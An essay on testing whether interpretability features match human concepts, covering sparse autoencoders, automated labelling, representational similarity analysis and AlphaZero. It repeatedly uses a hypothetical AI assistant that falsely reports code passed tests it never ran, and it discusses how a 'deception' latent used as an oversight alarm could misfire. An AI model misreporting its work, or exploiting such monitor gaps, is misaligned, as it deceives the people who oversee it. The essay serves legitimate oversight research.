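# Testing whether interpretable features in neural networks match human concepts

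## What a feature label claims

Interpretability research studies what happens inside artificial neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image classifiers. Many of its tools produce labelled features, which are components of a network's internal numbers, each with a short description such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "striped belly" or "deception". Anyone who uses these descriptions to judge a network needs them to be accurate. Checking them is hard, and neuroscientists, who have compared brains, people and models for decades, ran into many of the same problems first.

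### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers that the next layer uses as input. This list, treated as a vector, is called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each activation has 2,304 entries.

Single entries seldom mean much to a person. The leading idea about where the meaning sits is the linear representation hypothesis, on which a network stores concepts as directions in the space of activations. In symbols, the activation $h$ for an input $x$ is roughly a weighted sum,

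$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j ,$$

where $w_j$ is the direction for property $j$ (say, "is written in French") and $\rho_j(x)$ is the degree to which the input has that property. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words: take "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, also give a reason to expect directions. Most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so a later layer can pick out a concept in one step if it lies along a direction.

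A feature is a direction, a unit or a learned component of the activations that someone interprets as representing one thing. Elhage and colleagues considered a stricter definition, the presence of a concept that humans understand, but decided against it. A network that predicts how proteins fold might depend on a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed yet, and they wanted to count that as a feature too.

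A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number grows exponentially with $n$ if the directions need only be nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than there are dimensions. The features interfere with one another, because activity along one direction looks like faint activity along its neighbours. This interference stays low when features are sparse, that is, when any one input contains few of them.

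*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two independent features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each take the value 1 with a small probability $p$ and are otherwise 0. The network stores both in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that reads positive values as $f_1$ and negative values as $f_2$ is right whenever at most one feature is present. When both are present, with probability $p^2$, they cancel and $h$ is 0, the same as when neither is present. With $p = 0.01$, this decoder accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature, while the best linear decoder accounts for 50% at any $p$. So a stored feature can look absent when the wrong kind of decoder is used. Even the nonlinear decoder fails on one input in ten thousand, and a modest sample would probably not contain such an input.

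Researchers disagree about how much superposition real networks have. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds, but not in the neurons inside the layers. If Cammarata and Linsefors are right, researchers can do more of their work directly on neurons, but they would still have to describe what each neuron stands for. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, observe that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what the analyst counts as a single concept.

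### Sparse autoencoders and probes

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, one can try to recover the set. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of the network under study. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, define theirs as follows. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation with $D$ entries and let the dictionary have $F$ components, with $F$ much larger than $D$. The encoder computes a strength for each component:

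$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i}\cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right).$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so each component is either off or on to some degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation. It adds up one direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ per component, each multiplied by its strength, and a fixed offset $\mathbf{c}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{c}.$$

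Training minimises, on average over many activations,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2 .$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity, which pushes most strengths to zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The penalty includes the factor $\lVert \mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2$, the length of the component's direction, because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match, without making the strengths any sparser. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest strengths, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in the primer in *Position*.

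Each component of the dictionary is a latent, which becomes a candidate feature when someone labels it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to models as small as Pythia-70M. A year later, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Labels on the latents therefore could not describe the remaining variance, which was up to 35% of the total.

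Neither term of the loss measures meaning. Training favours dictionaries that rebuild activations from few components at a time, and researchers hope that these components are also meaningful. *Scaling Monosemanticity* calls the objective only a proxy for interpretability.

To train a supervised probe, a researcher picks a concept, gathers inputs with and without it, and fits a simple classifier, often logistic regression, to tell the two groups apart by their activations. The researcher therefore chooses the concept before finding a direction for it, whereas an SAE learns directions that someone names afterwards.

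A probe can therefore find only what somebody thought to look for. The standard cautionary example is a network trained on the board game Othello. It represented whether the piece on each square belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, but researchers had assumed it would represent whether the piece was black or white. *Scaling Monosemanticity* cites this episode in favour of SAEs because dictionary learning would not have required that assumption. That seems right about learning the dictionary, but somebody still has to name the latents and can make the same wrong guess when doing so.

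### From examples to a label

People cannot name millions of latents by hand. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) introduced the now common procedure for labelling neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open version for SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they pick 40 passages of 32 tokens, highlight the tokens on which it was active, and note how strongly it was active on each. A second language model reads the passages and writes a phrase that covers them. One label was "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", plus a clause about return and reversal. Labelling a million latents this way costs about $200.

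A latent that is active on one token in a thousand will be active about 10,000 times in a sample of 10 million tokens, but the labeller sees only 40 passages, so the label depends on which passages are chosen. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the passages that activate a latent most strongly tends to produce specific labels that miss the rest of what it responds to. Passages drawn evenly from all activation levels can produce labels too broad to be useful.

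The labeller also sees only inputs, so it can miss what a feature does to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that pushes a model towards the word "John", whether the text is about the author of the fourth Gospel or the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name. Paulo and colleagues found a similar latent that makes a model produce words about reputation, but it has no simple description in terms of the text before those words. Some newer methods, such as that of Tigges and colleagues, have AI agents run experiments on a neuron before describing it, but the usual starting point is still a description of the inputs that activate it most strongly.

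A label covers more than the passages it is based on. They show only that the latent was active on these 40 occasions, when the text was about a particular topic, but people use the label as a general rule. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) describes two rules that a label might express. Under the first, the unit is active on "all and only" the inputs that refer to the concept. Under the second, the unit is a causal mediator of the concept, meaning that the network uses the unit to process the concept. Both rules cover inputs that nobody has examined, and neither implies the other.

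"All" and "only" can also fail separately. Templeton and colleagues set out to show the "only" half, that the concept is reliably present when a latent is active. When their Golden Gate Bridge latent is strongly active, nearly every passage mentions the bridge. At lower strengths, it also responds to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the name gives a false sense of security, because the text has nothing to do with the bridge most of the time the latent is active. The "all" half is harder to check because it requires finding the concept in text where the latent is inactive.

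### A latent labelled "deception"

Suppose the SAE for an AI assistant contains a latent that activates most strongly on passages about a con man at work, a spy under a false name, a husband hiding an affair and a courtier plotting against his king. The labelling model calls it "deception". An overseer, meaning a person or institution that relies on labelled features to judge what a model is doing, uses the latent as an alarm. If its activation passes a threshold while the assistant works, a human reviews the conversation.

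The case is hypothetical but close to real ones. Templeton and colleagues reported latents for treacherous turns, biding one's time and secrecy, and many of the top passages for these latents read like film dialogue. They hoped that such features might one day reveal whether a model "is being deceptive or lying to us", but said they had not shown any of them to be useful for safety. They trained the SAEs on text that included no conversations in the human-assistant format, which is the kind an alarm would have to monitor.

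For the alarm to work, the latent must respond when the assistant itself deceives someone, including in tasks unrelated to fiction, such as when it reports that code passed tests it never ran. It should also stay below the threshold when a user asks for a summary of a spy novel. The top passages don't show whether the latent meets either requirement, and they are consistent with at least four accounts of what it is.

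The latent may track the human concept of deception, which is roughly trying to make someone believe something the speaker thinks is false, whatever the genre and whoever is speaking. The label suggests this account, but even if it is true, the overseer could get false alarms. Templeton and colleagues distinguish knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. A latent for the general concept could be active for all three, in which case the alarm would also go off at a spy novel.

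The latent may instead track something that accompanies deception in the training data, most obviously stories about liars. *Scaling Monosemanticity* notes that a model's training data includes countless stories of people betraying each other. In these stories the lie comes with a plot, a victim and a certain vocabulary, and a latent for any of these would have much the same top passages as a latent for deception. The coding assistant's false report would help distinguish them, because it is two lines of flat technical prose. A latent for deception should activate on it, while a latent for betrayal stories would not. Another latent from the same paper is easy to misread in this way. Its label describes someone who answers "I'm fine" or gives some other positive but insincere reply, and it was among the most active when people asked Claude questions such as "How are you doing?" This may only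 be because "I'm fine" usually follows that question in the training text, so the activation does not establish that Claude's cheerful answers were insincere.

A third possibility is model-internal structure, a regularity in the activations with no human counterpart. For example, the network might have one mechanism for any passage that requires keeping two versions of the facts apart. Lies, dramatic irony, surprise parties, counterfactual history and a user's request to keep a password secret would all activate it. People have no word for that class and no reason to group its members. A labeller who sees only the strongest cases would pick the nearest word available. OpenAI raised this possibility when it introduced automated labelling, suggesting that a unit might represent a single concept that humans do not understand or have words for.

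Finally, the latent may be a tool artefact, a product of the extraction method that matches no unit of the network's own computation. An SAE divides the activations among a fixed number of latents, and it may divide them differently with a different dictionary size or random start. *Scaling Monosemanticity* mentions the risk that an SAE could group fine-grained concepts related to dishonesty into latents in different ways, with different results. The labelling model also returns a phrase for whatever passages it receives, so a plausible label is weak evidence that the latent is real. The evidence is weaker still because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that dictionaries with randomly fixed parts score nearly as well as trained ones on the usual measures.

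### Systems that share no coordinates

The direct way to decide among these accounts would be to compare the network's representation of deception with a person's, but nobody can do that entry by entry. Elhage and colleagues point out that for many kinds of activation, including the residual stream, the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. If we multiply the activations by an invertible matrix $M$ and the weights that read them by $M^{-1}$, the internal numbers change but the network's outputs stay exactly the same. Two networks can therefore behave identically even when no entry in one matches any entry in the other.

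Neuroscientists have the same problem when they compare brains. They have no list that pairs the neurons in one person's visual cortex with those in another's, let alone with the voxels of a brain scan or the units of a computer model. So they present the same stimuli to both systems and compare the patterns of response, such as which stimuli each system treats as similar. To test the deception latent this way, researchers would give people and the network the same set of lies, honest mistakes, jokes, spy stories and false test reports, and check whether both group them in the same way.

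## Four ways a feature can correspond to a concept

Suppose researchers run that test and find that people and the network group the lies, jokes and false test reports the same way. An overseer might conclude that the latent means deception. Whether that follows depends on which of four things we take "means" to require.

Let $f(x)$ be the feature's activation on input $x$. The feature is active when $f(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Let $C(x)$ be 1 if competent people would apply the concept to $x$ and 0 otherwise. Let $D$ be the sample of inputs that researchers have examined.

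1. *Same extension.* On the inputs in $D$, the feature is active exactly where the concept applies: $f(x) > \theta$ if and only if $C(x) = 1$.
2. *Same generalisation.* The same equivalence holds on inputs outside $D$, including altered inputs that separate the concept from whatever usually accompanies it.
3. *Same relations.* Some pairing of the network's features with human concepts preserves the relations among them, and it pairs this feature with this concept. If people find deception closer to secrecy than to arithmetic, the paired features have the same order of closeness.
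4. *Same role.* The network uses the feature as people use the concept. Raising the feature changes the network's later computation and output in the way that coming to believe that the concept applies would change what a person concludes and does.

All four come in degrees, and a real feature would meet any of them only approximately.

Each of the four correspondences can hold while the other three fail. If $D$ contains only spy novels and weather reports, a latent for the vocabulary of espionage has the same extension as deception. But it is not active on the coding assistant's false report, its neighbours are other features of the genre, and the network uses it only to predict words like "dossier". An example of generalisation alone is more contrived. A latent might separate lies from honest text on every new input but fail on $D$, because $D$ consists of famous passages that the network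 has memorised and processes by another route. This latent would match only in generalisation if it also sat among features for punctuation and no later layer depended on it. Features for the four compass points could mirror the relations among the human concepts even though the one paired with "north" is active on text about the south. Finally, a network might treat a speaker's claims as unreliable and warn the user whenever some latent is active, as a person who had spotted a lie would. That latent could still sit among features for humour and respond mostly to sarcasm.

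### From similar geometry to the same concepts

The grouping test concerns relations, which neuroscientists usually measure as distances between a system's responses. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the kinds of evidence researchers offer for the claim that a brain area represents something. They note that comparisons of geometry across systems mostly address a different question, which is how two structures compare. To infer from similar geometry that two systems have the same concepts, one needs something like the following argument.

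1. The distances among the network's features match the distances among people's concepts.
2. These distances belong to the two systems, and researchers did not choose them to produce a match.
3. Only one pairing of features with concepts preserves the distances.
4. Different concepts lie at different points, so a feature at one concept's point cannot stand for another concept.
5. The network computes with its features in a way that the distances reflect, so a feature in a concept's place also does the concept's work.
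6. Therefore the paired features and concepts are the same.

The first premise is a matter of measurement. Philosophers and computer scientists have supplied a hard case for each of the next four.

Newman's objection is to premise 2. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman reviewed a book in which Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the external world. Newman replied with a theorem, quoted in *Is Structure Not Enough*, that for any collection, one can find a system of relations "having any assigned structure compatible with the cardinal number" of the collection. For example, we can assign a different letter to each of any 26 objects and define a relation that holds between two objects when the first one's letter comes earlier in the alphabet. The objects then have the structure of the alphabet, and we only needed to know that there were 26 of them. The claim that *some*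 relation gives them this structure is therefore almost empty. *Structural Representation Claims, Newman's Objection and the Glub Lemma* (2013) raises the same worry about the claim that a mathematical model of spacetime represents the world.

Interpretability researchers can't choose relations as freely as Newman's objection assumes, but an analyst who picks 20 latents from a dictionary of 34 million, and chooses a similarity measure after seeing the human data, still has enough freedom that a close match would be unsurprising. *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection* (2019) answers the objection by drawing on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who admitted only "founded" relations, meaning real, physical relations that someone could experience. Researchers can apply a similar restriction to networks by fixing the relation before they look, and choosing one that affects what later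 layers compute.

Symmetry is a problem for premise 3. If north, east, south and west are at the corners of a square, there are 24 ways to pair four features with them, and 8 of these preserve every distance, because rotating or reflecting a square doesn't change it. Only one of the 8 is right. With $n$ concepts all equally far apart, all $n!$ pairings preserve the distances. This matters for dictionaries of latents, because the directions in superposition are nearly perpendicular, and so nearly the same distance apart if they are equally long. The position of a latent's direction can therefore identify it only through small departures from equal spacing. Stimuli don't have this problem, because researchers know which text produced which response, but they have no such record of which feature goes with which concept.

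*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* separates two readings of Newman that correspond to these two cases. If we know only that some relations or other have a certain structure, we know little more than how many objects there are. If we know the structure of particular relations, our knowledge is far from trivial, but we still don't know which object is which.

Premise 4 fails when two concepts apply to the same things. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) defines a term's extension as the class of things the term is true of, and observes that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning. If they are alike in extension, a feature that is active on every picture of a creature with a heart is also active on every picture of a creature with a kidney. If researchers compute the distance between two features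 from the inputs that activate them, the distance between features for these two concepts will be zero, however many ordinary animal pictures they use.

Altered inputs can distinguish some concepts that apply to the same things in ordinary data, such as having a heart and having kidneys. A description of an animal that lives on dialysis after losing both kidneys should activate a feature for hearts but not a feature for kidneys. Testing for sameness of generalisation can therefore separate these concepts when testing for sameness of extension cannot. But it cannot separate "equilateral triangle" from "equiangular triangle", because no possible triangle is one without being the other. To tell which of those two concepts a feature stands for, one would have to look at its role, for example whether the network computes it by comparing sides or by comparing angles.

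Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data that stay encrypted throughout, is the hard case for premise 5. A toy version can add 5 and 9 in secret. The owner of the numbers adds a key to each and keeps the last two digits. With keys 40 and 71, the 5 becomes 45 and the 9 becomes 80. Without access to the originals, a computer adds 45 and 80, gets 125, and keeps 25. The owner adds the keys to get 111, keeps 11, and subtracts it from 25 to recover 14. If each number gets a fresh random key, the distance between two encrypted values reveals nothing about the distance between the originals. Real schemes can run any algebraic circuit, not just addition.

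Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, use the example to argue that a system can compute systematically with a feature that has no straightforward format in its activity. Such a feature has the right role but no visible geometry, which breaks the link that premise 5 needs. An overseer who relies on similar geometry has to fear the reverse, a feature with the right geometry but the wrong role. That kind of mismatch occurs too. Among the small networks they discuss, those with the most similar representations did not always compute the most similar functions. Encryption itself is an unlikely outcome of ordinary training. It is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this kind of inefficiency may push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats.

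### How far rich structure helps

Structuralists, who think a concept's relations to other concepts largely determine what it is, have a good reply to several of these cases. The square and the equally spaced points are special because some of their distances are equal. Ten concepts can be paired with ten features in 3,628,800 ways, but if all 45 distances among the concepts differ, at most one pairing preserves them. Human concepts are also arranged asymmetrically. Deception, for example, is close to fraud and flattery and depends on the concept of belief, and no other concept has a matching set of relations. Even the concepts of hearts and kidneys can be distinguished if the comparison includes neighbouring concepts and counts more than shared instances, because people associate hearts with pulses and kidneys with urine.

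I think this reply deals with exact symmetry but not with measurement noise. Two concepts remain interchangeable if their distances to everything else differ by less than the noise. Such concepts are usually close neighbours, such as deception and stories about betrayal, which are the candidates the overseer needs to tell apart. A matching procedure will also return a best pairing even if nothing in the network corresponds to deception. Rich structure therefore narrows the candidates, but the remaining one still has to be tested in some other way.

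### Decoding, use and error

Many neuroscientists use a pragmatic standard, which Lampinen and colleagues adopt and credit to the philosopher Rosa Cao. By this standard, a pattern of activity represents something if researchers can reliably decode the expected information from it and if intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way. Pohl and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Salzman, Britten and Newsome that fits this standard well. Neurons in MT, a visual area of the monkey brain, respond to particular directions of motion. When the experimenters stimulated neurons that responded most to one direction, the monkeys' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction.

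The standard combines a form of sameness of extension with a coarse form of sameness of role. It does not test relations, and it can miss a failure to generalise, as a slight extension of a toy example from Pohl and colleagues shows. Suppose every red apple in one orchard is ripe, every green apple is unripe, and a person chooses which apples to eat by their colour. A researcher can decode ripeness perfectly from neurons that respond only to colour, and stimulating the neurons for red makes the person more likely to eat. The colour neurons therefore pass both tests as a representation of ripeness.

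Information theory makes the fault visible. Write $s$ for ripeness, $r$ for the neural response and $n$ for colour. Entropy $H$ measures uncertainty about a variable, and mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Pohl and colleagues define sensitivity and its conditional version as

$$\frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{I(s;r\mid n)}{H(s\mid n)} .$$

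In this orchard the first quantity is 1, its maximum. The second is undefined because colour completely determines ripeness, which makes both the numerator and the denominator zero, so we cannot answer the question from these data. In a second orchard, where colour and ripeness vary independently, the conditional sensitivity of the colour neurons is 0.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three stricter criteria, each with a test, for whether a pattern of activations in a language model represents a property. If BERT, an early language model from Google, rejected "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, a researcher might blame the error on the model treating "waltzes" as a verb. To assess that explanation, one needs to know what it means for a pattern of activations to represent a word's part of speech, and to get it wrong.

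- *Information.* The activations carry information about the property. A probe trained on some inputs should predict the property from the activations on others.
- *Use.* The system uses that information to perform its task. If researchers remove the information and leave everything else alone, the output should get worse in the expected way. Erasing whether a subject is singular or plural should move a model from 99% "is" and 1% "are" to about 50% each. A move to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would also be worse, but it would be no evidence that the model had used the information about number.
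- *Misrepresentation.* An activation can be wrong about its input. If researchers correct the activation so that probes read "waltzes" as a noun, and the diagnosis was right, BERT should rate the sentence as more likely to be grammatical.

Both interventions must leave other properties unchanged, which is hard when one vector carries information about many properties. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim they are necessary and sufficient.

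Two later papers do not require the third condition, misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which asks when a model has something like beliefs, finds it redundant. It keeps conditions similar to information and use, and adds coherence and uniformity, which have no counterpart in the conditions for linguistic properties in general.

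For an overseer, though, the possibility of error matters a great deal. A latent that is active on betrayal stories but not on the coding assistant's false report could be a poor detector of deception or a perfect detector of betrayal stories, and a list of its activations fits both descriptions. Harding's correction test can help tell them apart. Researchers could increase the latent's activation on the false test report and see whether the model begins to treat the report as a lie, for instance by answering differently when someone asks whether the tests passed. If the model begins to add plot twists instead, "deception" is the wrong label for the latent.

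*Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about it less general and so less explanatory. That is a real drawback for a theory of representation, but it matters less for the deception alarm. An overseer who has tested a latent on fiction and wants to rely on it in coding is moving to a new task, and a task-relative standard makes clear that the tests on fiction are not yet evidence for the new use.

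### Chess concepts that people did not have

The comparisons so far start with a human concept and test whether the network has it too. Research on chess has also worked in the other direction. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can still be predicted from its activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

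They treated a concept as a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in the activations of one layer. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it searches through possible continuations, prefers one and rejects others. Let $\mathbf{z}_t^{+}$ be the activation $t$ moves into the preferred line and $\mathbf{z}_t^{-}$ the activation at the same depth of a worse line. The method finds the sparsest direction that is consistently at least as strong in the preferred line:

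$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T .$$

For concepts that involve avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way. No human label enters at any point.

Most directions found in this way are of little interest, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not yet learned the concept, meaning that it agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating it. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students trained this way improved far more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.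 The second filter, for novelty, kept a direction only if it could be reconstructed more accurately from activations on AlphaZero's own games than from activations on grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

The researchers then worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles from three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers did not name or describe any of the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

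| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 of 52 puzzles correct (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on 8, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems fair. Puzzles varied in difficulty, and seeing several strange AlphaZero moves may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to rule out this priming, but the study included such a comparison only for the network students.

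The experiment is mainly evidence about generalisation, because the players had to apply a pattern to positions they had not seen. A similar experiment could test correspondence without a label, by showing people examples of what activates a feature and checking whether they can extend it to new cases as the network does. The study also provides some evidence about relations, since a graph linking one new concept to known ones connected it with gaining space and with recapturing material. There is less evidence about the concepts' role inside AlphaZero, because the directions came from comparing lines of play, and the study reports no experiment that changed a direction to see whether AlphaZero chose a different move.

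The same concept shows how a label can mislead. In one puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero provokes a small weakness near the black king with a bishop move, and some moves later gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop to gain a long-term advantage. In another, it prepares an unusual pawn advance in front of its own king. A grandmaster called the idea useful but "not natural", and Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't immediately clear what the positions have in common. They add that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing concepts, because people already associate words with particular ideas. A labelling model that saw these positions would probably write "queen sacrifice" or "provoking a weakness", and a reader would think the feature represents something chess players have known for centuries.

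## How neuroscience compares representational geometries

The chess experiment compared people's moves with a network's. Neuroscientists instead compare the internal responses of two systems, by presenting both with the same stimuli and checking whether stimuli that evoke similar responses in one system also do so in the other.

### Comparing similarities instead of units

Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) show in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* that the neurons of two brains cannot be paired exactly, because different individuals have different numbers of neurons. A voxel, the smallest volume that a functional MRI (fMRI) scan measures, pools the activity of many neurons, so it has no exact counterpart in another brain either. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) cites this lack of exact pairing as a reason it is hard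 to test computer models against brain recordings or to compare species.

An idea from psychology offers a way around the problem. In 1970 Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that researchers should compare the relations among objects with the relations among their mental representations, rather than look for a resemblance between each object and its representation. The representation of a square need not be square, but it should be more like the representation of a rectangle than like that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. They called this a second-order isomorphism (an isomorphism is a match between two structures).

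Similarities between activity patterns may also be useful to the brain. Noda, Aschauer and colleagues (2024), in *Representational maps in the brain*, consider a brain that gives every stimulus its own pattern of activity, with all the patterns equally different. Such a brain could tell everything apart, but it could not use the pattern for an unfamiliar fruit to guess whether the fruit is edible. If similar things have similar patterns, an animal can make guesses about things it has never met. This gives some reason to think the brain uses the distances between patterns, which partly answers Newman's objection that an analyst can always find relations with the right structure.

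### Building and comparing two RDMs

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) divides representational similarity analysis (RSA) into three steps. Researchers compute the distances within each system, compare the systems, and test whether the match could be due to chance.

Neuroscientists first take the activity pattern $\mathbf{h}_i$ for each stimulus $i$ and compute the distance $D_{ij} = d(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}_j)$ for every pair. The table of these distances is the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), and the arrangement it describes is the system's representational geometry. Common choices for $d$ are the Euclidean distance and the correlation distance, $1 - r$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two patterns across neurons or voxels. Researchers can also build an RDM from behaviour, such as people's judgements of how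 different two things are or how often people confuse them, which lets them compare a network's geometry with people's concepts.

Suppose system A places a dog, a cat, a car and a truck at 0, 1, 5 and 7 on a line, and system B places them at 2, 0, 6 and 7. With the stimuli in that order, the RDMs are

$$D_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&5&7\\ 1&0&4&6\\ 5&4&0&2\\ 7&6&2&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad D_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0&2&4&5\\ 2&0&6&7\\ 4&6&0&1\\ 5&7&1&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

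An RDM is symmetric with zeros on its diagonal, so in the second step researchers correlate only the six numbers above the diagonal in one RDM with the matching six in the other. Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations, which use only the order of the distances, because brain measurements may distort distances in ways that no model of the representation predicts.

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B | Rank in A | Rank in B |
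|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, cat | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dog, car | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Dog, truck | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Cat, car | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Cat, truck | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Car, truck | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The squared differences between the ranks add up to 12. Spearman's rank correlation for $n = 6$ pairs is therefore

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 12}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{72}{210} \approx 0.66 .$$

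Both systems separate the animals from the vehicles, but the animal closer to the vehicles is the cat in A and the dog in B.

The third step is to estimate how often a match this good would occur by chance. One way is to shuffle one system's stimulus labels and recompute the correlation. Four labels have 24 possible orders, and 5 of them, including the true one, give a correlation of at least 0.66. A match this good would occur about a fifth of the time if the labels were assigned at random, so four stimuli are far too few.

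Because RSA does not pair units, it can compare very different kinds of data. For example, *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* uses Spearman correlations between RDMs for 24 objects to relate fMRI responses, electrical recordings from the scalp and the layers of an artificial network.

### Monkeys and people looking at 92 pictures

Kriegeskorte and colleagues used RSA to compare inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual system that responds to objects, in monkeys and humans. Two monkeys saw 92 pictures of isolated objects, each for about a tenth of a second, while electrodes recorded from a total of 674 single neurons. Four people saw the same pictures in an fMRI scanner while they watched a small cross for changes of colour. The analysis used the 316 human IT voxels that responded most strongly to pictures. The researchers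 built one RDM for each species using the correlation distance, and did not select neurons or voxels to improve the match between species.

The 92 pictures form 4,186 pairs. Across these pairs, the monkey and human distances had a correlation of 0.49. Based on 10,000 random shufflings of the labels, the probability of such a match by chance was below 0.0001. For both species, an algorithm that grouped the pictures by distance, without being given any categories, separated animate from inanimate objects and, among the animate ones, faces from bodies.

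A shared split between animate and inanimate things could produce the whole correlation, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues also computed it within subsets of the pairs.

| Pairs of pictures | Correlation between monkey and human distances |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.49 |
| Both animate | 0.51 |
| Both inanimate | 0.20 |
| One animate, one inanimate | 0.19 |
| Both of humans (faces and bodies) | 0.66 |
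| Both human faces | −0.05, not significant |
| Both animal faces | 0.12, not significant |

The match therefore goes beyond the main split, but it is weaker among inanimate objects and undetectable among human faces. The figure of 0.66 for pictures of humans is probably due in large part to the division between faces and bodies. Each of the two face sets had only 12 pictures, so the study could have missed a modest correlation within them. Still, a good overall match can coexist with no match among closely related items. This matters to an overseer because deception and stories about betrayal are also closely related.

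For comparison with the 0.49, the study also found a correlation of 0.38 between human IT and human early visual cortex, which hardly separated animate from inanimate objects. The researchers attribute that correlation to visual similarity, probably of shape, which both areas reflect. So two areas that represent objects quite differently can still have fairly similar RDMs. The case for shared categories in monkeys and people rests less on the overall correlation than on the matching groups and the failure of simpler models, including one of early visual cortex, to produce them.

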